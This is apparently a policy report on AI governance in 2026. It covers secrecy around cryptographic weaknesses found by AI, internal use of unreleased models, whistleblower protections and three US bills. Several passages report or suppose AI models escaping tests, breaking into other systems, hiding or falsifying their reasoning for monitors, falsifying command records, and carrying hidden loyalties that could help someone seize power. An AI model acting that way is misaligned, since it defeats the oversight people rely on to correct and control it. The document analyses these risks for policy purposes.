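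How much time secrecy gives defenders depends on how soon others find the same weakness. Suppose that replacing the weak cryptography takes three years at a steady pace, and that a hostile state has a 40% chance each year of finding the weakness. The secret would then have only about a 22% chance of lasting all three years. It would still be worth keeping, because a third of the systems would be safe after one year and two-thirds after two. But this works only if the systems' owners know they need to replace something, so keeping the warning secret too would protect only the owners who had been told.

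Pausing research is harder to justify on these grounds than withholding a method. A pause reduces the risk of theft, but it also stops the companies from learning whether the new standards have weaknesses of their own. Tighter security around a small group of researchers would address that risk without giving up this knowledge, provided the security could stop a foreign intelligence service.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers

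The NSA had a similar dispute with universities almost fifty years earlier. Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on cryptography in secret. Then academics such as Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford began publishing powerful new methods. In a 1977 letter, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned a professional society of engineers that its members might break arms-export rules by presenting such work at an international conference. He said he was writing as a private citizen. The researchers went ahead, though Hellman presented papers for two of his students because a university lawyer worried about the students' legal position.

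The following year, the government imposed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it after he protested publicly. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then argued in public that unrestricted publication could damage national security, and asked academics to discuss a compromise.

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought the two sides together in 1980. Early in 1981, their study group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and explain why, and an advisory committee could consider disagreements, but authors could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would discourage research and the agency had not shown that review was necessary.

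Many authors submitted papers, and the NSA objected to few of them. This suggests that most cryptographic research was less dangerous than the agency had feared, though researchers with the most sensitive results may have been the least willing to submit them. The arrangement also could not stop someone who was determined to release a paper. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but a reviewer passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties activist, who posted it online.

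The 1981 approach had two advantages over the reported requests of 2026. Researchers could read the rules, and they kept the final decision. An outside committee is also valuable because the NSA, which breaks into foreign systems, has a reason to keep a newly discovered weakness for its own use. For years before 2017, it secretly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It told Microsoft only after losing control of its hacking tool, which criminals and foreign governments then used to attack computers without the fix. If the NSA had the right to see AI companies' discoveries first, it would face the same temptation much more often.

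Voluntary review may be easier to organise now, because only a few companies can run the most capable models. It may also be less voluntary than it was in 1981, when a professor could ignore the NSA's advice with little consequence. An AI company needs the government's goodwill for other things, including its customers' access to new models.

### What American law lets the government hold back

American courts almost never allow a prior restraint, an official order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government would struggle to meet that standard for the cryptography findings because it announced that they posed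 no immediate and widespread threat.

Courts might treat technical instructions differently from history. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He relied partly on a law that restricts nuclear weapons information. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. No comparable law covers cryptographic mathematics in general. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that export licences for encryption code were an unlawful prior restraint, but it withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and never issued a final one.

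The government has much more power over information it owns and people who have agreed to keep secrets. It can classify its own research, attach conditions to work it pays for, and order secrecy for some patent applications. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld a former CIA officer's duty to submit his writing for review because he had signed an agreement to do so. The NSA's proposed security clearances are especially important for this reason. A researcher who accepts one normally signs a similar agreement, and the government could then restrict publication without meeting the standard for a prior restraint. Reuters' sources also said some foreign cryptographers feared losing access to their own work.

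A government request does not violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, but a threat may. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. To use that rule, an AI company would have to sue and show that the NSA's request came with a threat. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to try. The law is also less settled on whether the amendment protects a company's right to run codebreaking experiments than on whether it protects the right to publish the results.

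### Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview

A company can also choose secrecy for itself. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to the organisations in Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic later expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, but The Information reported that it did so because the government had asked.

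Restricting a model resembles coordinated disclosure more closely than restricting a mathematical result does. Mythos could find thousands of separate flaws, each in software whose maker could fix it, so giving those makers the model first led directly to repairs. Anthropic also described the danger publicly, and Britain's AI Security Institute published its own findings within days, so outsiders did not have to rely on the company's account.

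The weakness of Anthropic's approach was that one company decided who counted as a defender. A hospital outside the programme had to wait for its suppliers to fix the software it used. Defense One repeats an official's claim that even the NSA's own team of test hackers lost access to Mythos in June, because their authority to use it came through Glasswing.

Government restrictions can block defenders as well as attackers. After Washington made Anthropic suspend access to some of its models that month, more than a hundred technology and security executives complained that the decision had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Many of them worked for companies that wanted to use or sell the models, but their point holds whoever imposes the restriction, and the longer a restriction lasts,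 the more it harms the people it is supposed to protect.

### Withholding a method and withholding a danger

Mythos and the cryptography findings show that a developer can publish a warning without publishing instructions. A useful warning would tell people what kind of system is at risk, how urgent the risk is and what to do about it. The developer would share the method only with those who need it to build or check a defence. Britain's AI Security Institute did much the same when it announced that OpenAI's models had broken into its hardest test network.

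The NSA's December warning met part of this standard. The agency told organisations which cryptography to move to, and Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, report that its guidance also listed methods that operators of government systems should find and remove. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he could not share all the details of a briefing he had received, but he named two widely used families of cryptography that the public should assume were affected. A security manager could act on this information without knowing how any attack would work.

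A warning without details can do harm. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts said they had no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but still urged businesses to switch quickly. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Rumours had already caused alarm before officials said anything. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, finds that many of these rumours were apparently based on a misreading of a computer scientist's prediction.

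Rivals can learn from a warning that there is something to find, even if it leaves out the method. That may justify delaying a warning for a few weeks while defenders prepare, but it is a poor reason to delay for months when, as here, replacements already exist and organisations need years to install them. Most of the people who had to act learned of the problem in December, although the government and the companies had been discussing it since the summer. Some of the time in between probably went on checking the findings and writing the guidance, but outsiders cannot tell how much because the companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, along with the methods.

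## Unreleased models: company reports and employees who speak out

OpenAI and Anthropic came across the cryptographic weaknesses while testing models that nobody outside the companies could use. Most rules for frontier AI take effect only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model. California's transparency reports, the EU's model reports and the White House's voluntary reviews all work this way, so they may never apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own staff.

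That may soon describe the most dangerous models. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, and the article gives no estimate of how many employees agree with them. But their account fits METR's finding in August that agents at OpenAI had escaped from a test and falsified records of their own commands.

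If a developer thinks its model is too dangerous to sell, keeping it inside the company would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would also cut off the public's main source of information about the model. Under SB 53, the developer can use the model every day without publishing a report on it.

Both companies told Mills that they were being careful. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model so it could improve security first. Better security before training can prevent a theft or an escape, while a slower release may just prolong internal use.

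### How automated research widens the gap

Internal use matters more when a model helps build the next one. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average.

AI speeds up research projects less than it speeds up researchers' own work, because part of research is waiting for experiments to run. Suppose a third of a project's time goes on waiting that AI cannot shorten, and AI makes the rest four times as fast. The project then takes 1/3 + (2/3 ÷ 4) = 1/2 of the original time, so it is twice as fast overall. That happens to be close to the speed-up of just under two that Anthropic estimated in the private version of its August risk report.

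Suppose a company finishes a model on January 1, uses it for research and releases it on June 1. If research runs at twice the old speed, the company does ten months of ordinary work in those five months. By the time outsiders read the system card, the company may already be using a successor that the first model helped to build. At four times the old speed, the company would do twenty months of work before the release, and even a report every three months would cover a year's worth of change.

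Faults can also pass from one model to the next. A misaligned or hacked model could skew safety research, leave weaknesses in the company's code or poison the data that trains its successor, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 paper by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) add in *Catastrophic Liability* that internal models may have wider permissions than public ones and be invisible to regulators. A public model's millions of customers will complain about some of its faults, but only the company's own staff and monitoring can catch a bad line of code that an internal model has inserted into the training software.

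### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining the systems that train other models. They include models that customers can also use, because a released model can do just as much damage from inside the company. Their proposed disclosures fall into four categories, each with benefits and risks:

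| Category | Example | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Share of internal computing that goes to these models | Indicates how fast the company is automating research | Rivals may speed up their own automation |
| Use | How long models work without human direction | Indicates how large an accident could become | Rivals may learn the company's methods |
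| Safeguards | Results of attempts to fool the monitoring | Lets experts judge the safeguards and find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, may learn how to get past them |
| Governance | Who can use the models, and which uses are banned | Shows whether a few insiders control them | The company may avoid looking closely for problems it would have to report |

To address most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They want a report at least every 90 days, and sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its models. A section in each new system card would be easier to produce, but it would miss work that did not contribute to a released model.

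They would start with four questions that they think impose little burden. How do the company's internal models differ in ability from its public ones? What safeguards apply to the internal models? Which worrying behaviours does the company look for, and how would it respond to them? What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The last question may be the most useful, because a company can answer much of it with a number, without revealing trade secrets. If the share fell from 90% to 30% in a year, outsiders would know that people were losing track of how the company built its models. The number could still mislead if an engineer approved hundreds of changes a day, so the company would also have to describe how its experts review changes.

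Outsiders can't tell whether the answers are true, which is a harder problem. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A company could honestly describe its monitoring as strong and be wrong. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because published claims create a record that regulators can later use against them. But someone still has to discover that a claim is false. California needed a subpoena to learn how many losses of control OpenAI had not published.

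### What the law already requires

SB 53 covers internal use. It requires a large developer's published safety framework to explain how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively in its own work, and how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight.

Under SB 53, developers' confidential summaries of internal risks are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", according to *Artificial intelligence models*, the California Senate's analysis of the bill. The developer proposes that other schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made some of this information public, but legislators removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis.

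New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks and quarterly confidential summaries from January 2027. Under the EU's Code, companies disclose internal use only in the model report, which they may not have to submit for a model they have never put on the market.

Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use a company must give. A developer could send California a page stating that it had assessed the risk and found it low. The next summary might use different measures, and officials could not tell whether anything had changed. Requiring the same few answers every quarter would fix this with little effort and would also let officials compare companies.

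### Is secret development itself a danger?

Some critics think secrecy itself makes powerful AI more dangerous, so even a complete confidential report would not satisfy them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, argued this in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a person. Kokotajlo expected a leading company to automate its own research and tell few outsiders about its progress.

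One of his concerns is the safety case, the argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe. In a secret project, only a small group can check it, and those people work under the same deadlines, hear the same arguments and may own shares in the company. If the company published the safety case, many more experts could look for mistakes. METR's reviews of Anthropic support this point, because even a short outside reading found weaknesses in the company's evidence.

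His other concern is power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them may refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could help a small group take power:

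- A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone inside a developer could give models a hidden loyalty, which would persist when governments and armies began to use them.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

Automated research could put one company far ahead of its rivals. It also makes a model's hidden loyalties more likely to go unnoticed, because fewer employees understand how the model was made. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for such loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions.

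The argument describes a possibility and is not evidence that anyone is planning it. It also depends on AI that can replace far more of a government's workforce than today's can. But if the danger is that a president or an intelligence service will misuse a powerful model, a confidential report to a single agency of the same government does not help. At least one recipient, such as a legislature, a court or the public, would have to be independent of whoever might misuse the model.

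Other researchers fear that openness would help rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies protected their secrets so poorly that China could easily steal them. He wanted much tighter security around research methods and model weights. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that news of a sudden shift towards internal use could make rivals race. Kokotajlo once shared this worry, but came to think that competitors would go as fast as they could anyway, and that China's government would probably find out even if the American public did not.

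These positions conflict less than they seem to. A company can keep its weights and methods secret and still publish what its models can do, who may use them and why it considers them safe. The positions do conflict when the evidence for safety would also help a rival, as with METR's redacted findings on the speed of Anthropic's research.

### Which employees the law protects

Employees can see what companies redact, so they may be the first to notice a false safety case or a leader's misuse of a model. But companies can discourage them from speaking. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, even on the basis of public facts, or lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused when he left, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed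 down after press coverage.

In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks the group feared were not yet regulated.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. SB 53 partly fills this gap for some employees of frontier developers. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment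 to the annual defence bill.

| | California's general law | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees in California | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A violation of any law or regulation | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |
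| Whom they may tell | Government, or people inside the company | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company |
| Are the press and private evaluators covered? | No | No | No |

Suppose an engineer who maintains a company's computers discovers that an internal model could carry out a cyberattack causing $300 million of damage. SB 53's protection for reporting dangers would not apply, because the damage is below its $1 billion threshold and the engineer's job is not to manage safety risks. The federal bill would probably protect a report to a regulator. OnLabor's *The fight to protect AI whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure.

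SB 53 does help that engineer indirectly, by making it illegal for large developers to break their published safety frameworks. An employee who reports such a breach is now reporting a violation of the law, so California's general statute should protect the engineer as well as the safety team. Here too, a precise framework is more useful than a vague one, because employees can tell when the company has broken it.

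Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) explains that the developer must give the employee monthly updates on any investigation and give officers and directors quarterly summaries. The summaries would make it harder for directors to claim they weren't told about a concern. SB 53 doesn't cover contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill.

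The federal bill would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against protected reports. Whistleblowers could reveal trade secrets to oversight bodies but not to the public, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. Existing federal law allows this only when someone reports a suspected crime or other violation in confidence to an official or a lawyer. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days.

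Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but want three additions. The first is a penalty for imposing a silencing agreement at all. An employee who doesn't know an agreement is unenforceable will obey it, so a protection that works only in court comes too late. Federal securities rules already punish such agreements, and one company paid $18 million in the 2024 fiscal year. The second is protection for unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off when they find something embarrassing. The third is an explicit ban on taking away an employee's shares in retaliation. Many AI companies' shares have no public market, so employees can often sell them only when the company allows it.

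Retaliation is hard to prove under any of these laws. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. SB 53 makes such cases somewhat easier to win. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

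### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Three dismissals at OpenAI that autumn showed the limits of these protections. On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

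OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure.

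The three gave their own account on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to The Information, which had published a story about a technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had damaged their own work, since they were trying to get several companies to agree to limits on such techniques. Each also answered a more specific concern:

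- **Korbak** said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation as it went along.
- **Balesni** had been discussing the proposed limits with people outside OpenAI. He said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared, kept his managers informed and understood that senior leaders supported the work.
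- **Wang** said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she said, she told the executive within minutes.

The researchers' account is more detailed but not necessarily correct. Employers often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal, and three people defending their reputations may leave things out. If Korbak or Balesni did send outsiders details of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company had a legitimate security concern, because those details could help a thief. Much of the dispute should be checkable. Wang's request to the IT department would normally leave a record, and METR should have its own copies of Korbak's messages. OpenAI has published nothing that would let outsiders make these checks.

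The law probably protects none of the three, even if their account is accurate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who explained that California protects reports to the government or inside the company, but not to private organisations or the press. METR is a private organisation, and so are the other companies involved in Balesni's work. Wang's case, as she describes it, involves no report of wrongdoing, so the law would probably not protect her unless she could show that OpenAI used the email as a pretext. The federal bill would not change this, because it does not cover disclosures to private evaluators either.

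Bullock thought disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not have legal protection. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees. But OpenAI had invited METR in, and an investigator cannot do much if employees fear being fired for answering questions. A narrower law could protect good-faith answers to an evaluator the company itself had invited, within the written scope of the investigation. Korbak might then have known what he was allowed to say. The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind.

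They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the evaluators OpenAI let in that November. Under Apollo's terms, the company still has a say in whether the public hears what employees tell an evaluator.

Less than two months after the dismissals, employees were among those who told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. They went to the press, where whistleblower law protects them least and readers cannot check what they say. Reporting to California's Attorney General would have given them a better legal claim and reached an official who can subpoena test records. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports that covered employees make under SB 53.

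## Three bills before the US Congress

Three proposals before Congress would give the federal government power to stop a dangerous model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies mostly on private audits and disclosure. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government testers inside the companies. It is still a discussion draft, which the sponsors released on December 2.

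*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| | FRONTIER (revised November) | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |
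| Who tests models | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Condition for release | No approval and no binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government tests and safety standards |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| Models used inside the company | Incident reports and audits of the developer | Approval rule applies at release | Tests before internal use |
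| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

### One model under each bill

Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1. It wants to give its own researchers access on March 15 and customers access on June 1. In April, during a hacking test, the model escapes onto the internet and breaks into another organisation's computers, but nobody is hurt.

Under FRONTIER, the company would already have published a safety framework, and a private, government-licensed verification organisation would audit it. Staff could start using the model on March 15 without federal permission. The company would have to report the April escape to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which summarises the July version, lists loss of control and theft of a model's weights as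 reportable incidents without requiring, as SB 53 does, that somebody die or be injured. The company would therefore probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The company would also file a transparency report before June 1. The government could suspend the model's development or deployment, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains in its argument for the July bill. The release would go ahead if officials did nothing.

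FRONTIER's supporters see this restraint as a strength. Samuel Hammond, the foundation's chief economist, praised the bill for keeping Congress, the courts and the public informed without managing how companies build models. Private verifiers could also change their methods faster than Congress can change a law. But an auditor can only hold a company to existing standards, and FRONTIER would let the company set many of them.

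Under MONITOR, official inaction would block a model's release instead of allowing it. A private organisation would test the model, and the company could not release it on June 1 unless the government had approved it. This requirement matters most for models with downloadable weights. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does, though a law could require officials to follow a published procedure.

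The drawback is that approval for release comes too late to have prevented the April escape, and the rule would not stop the company's researchers from using the model in the meantime. A slow decision could even widen the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can see. If approval took until September 1, only staff would have the model for five and a half months, up from two and a half under the original plan.

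SAFE would involve the government earliest. Its evaluators would test the model before internal use begins on March 15, and would be well placed to notice the April escape themselves. The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the June release if the model seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and due process for developers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

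SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a victim in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation without waiting for a regulator to act. This would give developers a reason to contain their models even when no official is watching. If a customer asks a model to test one company's network and it also attacks a second company, the second attack is clearly unintended. Intention would be harder for a court to judge if the customer gave a vague instruction and the model interpreted it aggressively.

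This early access puts a lot of trust in one department. A Commerce Secretary could block a model for political reasons or approve one because its developer was an ally, and evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the company's views. SAFE would reduce the risk of companies misleading the government, but the public would still need a way to tell whether the government was using what it learned.

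### How FRONTIER dropped preemption

FRONTIER began as part of a much larger bill. In early June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The draft included rules for frontier developers and also covered subjects such as grants for teaching people about AI.

The draft would also have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Preemption soon became the main objection. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

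One argument for preemption is that a company releases the same model in every state, so it may have to meet fifty sets of rules for one product. A company can satisfy both California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and New York's 72-hour deadline by meeting the shorter one. But if one state required a company to keep detailed records of users' conversations so that investigators could trace misuse, and another required it to delete them, no single system could comply with both. A national regulator could also hire specialists and see classified intelligence, which most states cannot do.

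The argument against preemption is that a weak federal law would stop states from passing stronger ones. Congress had not passed any of these proposals by December 2026, while California had enacted a law that missed the summer's break-ins and then proposed a stronger one, all in little more than a year. Three years is also a long time in AI, and a state that discovered a new danger in the first month of preemption would have had to persuade Congress to act or wait for preemption to end.

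Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, FRONTIER, on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. This version would have overridden only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. States would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI.

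The July version also improved other provisions. In its comparison *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft, unlike state laws, did not require actual harm for an incident to count, but left out models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The July bill added such deception. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions that Trahan's office published.

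The narrower preemption still covered the subjects that mattered most for catastrophic risk. It would probably have covered California's November proposals for outside verification and wider incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that helped lead the campaign to have the White House's review framework published. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations.

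The July bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. It gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and on licensing auditors. If the president signed it on January 1 and state laws lapsed that day, the federal replacements might not exist until June 30, and agencies often miss such deadlines. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes auditing, supported the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready. That would address much of the concern about a gap, but not the concern that the permanent standard would be weak.

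The July bill also created the Under Secretary's post without the funding and hiring provisions in the June draft. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the draft had authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let the government pay technical experts more than its usual salaries. Congress would still have had to vote the money each year, but $100 million is ten times the current budget of the department's testing centre. A regulator with a small staff cannot do much of the work of licensing auditors, writing rules and reading incident reports.

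In November, Trahan made FRONTIER's requirements a federal minimum that states could exceed. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), she also added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors by itself. Obernolte has not formally joined this version, but Trahan says they are still talking.

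He may have required preemption in exchange for his support. Not every Republican seems to require it. Maloy, the Republican behind SAFE, praised that bill for leaving "room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

### What developers and advocates want

Companies that these bills would regulate have also made proposals. OpenAI's federal blueprint goes well beyond publishing a safety framework. It would have private assessors examine frontier models before release, with a central role for CAISI. Developers would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption from lawsuits in return for accepting private oversight.

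The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds three parts of the blueprint unfinished. A check before release works only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. The private assessors would have to build an industry almost from nothing. The blueprint states liability only as a single principle, although liability would give companies a reason to take their other duties seriously. Courts would need to know who could sue, for what harm, and what a careful developer should have done.

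The institute also questions whether private assessors are necessary, since with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent. The choice between government and private testing is the main difference between SAFE and the other two bills, and a rough calculation favours SAFE. Placing ten evaluators at each of five companies, at $500,000 per evaluator for pay and equipment, would cost $25 million a year. That is two and a half times the testing centre's budget but only a quarter of what the June draft would have authorised. Hiring would probably be harder than funding, however, because the government would compete with the developers for the same specialists, and private assessors could offer higher salaries.

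Anthropic has circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of the text. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

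Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft also provides for a 45-day court order and would preempt some state laws.

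Anthropic has some reason to want limits on the government's power. The administration had already made it suspend access to a model, and a company in that position could benefit from a clear legal test and a judge independent of the White House. The company told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June.

Critics think the limits would protect developers too much. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. It would do so if the new test replaced the government's existing powers, because officials who suspected a serious danger but could not show that it was imminent would have to let the release proceed.

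The details support some of this criticism. The list of dangers omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which SB 53 covers. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. If they found the danger on the third day of a 30-day assessment, they could wait until day 33 to tell the government. A deadline that ran from the discovery would be as easy to write and much safer.

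ARI and its allies set out nearly the opposite priorities in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. They also called for more examination of models before companies deploy them to customers or their own staff. Their best evidence was the summer's break-ins, which happened at companies that already had published frameworks and voluntary commitments. More disclosure would have revealed those failures sooner but might not have prevented them.

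FRONTIER meets the letter's demand on state laws but not its demand for binding standards. SAFE comes closest to meeting all of the letter's demands. The letter leaves open how a government would write good standards for something it has only begun to learn to measure. A bad standard can be worse than none if it gives companies an official reason to stop looking for other dangers.

### Limits on how fast models improve

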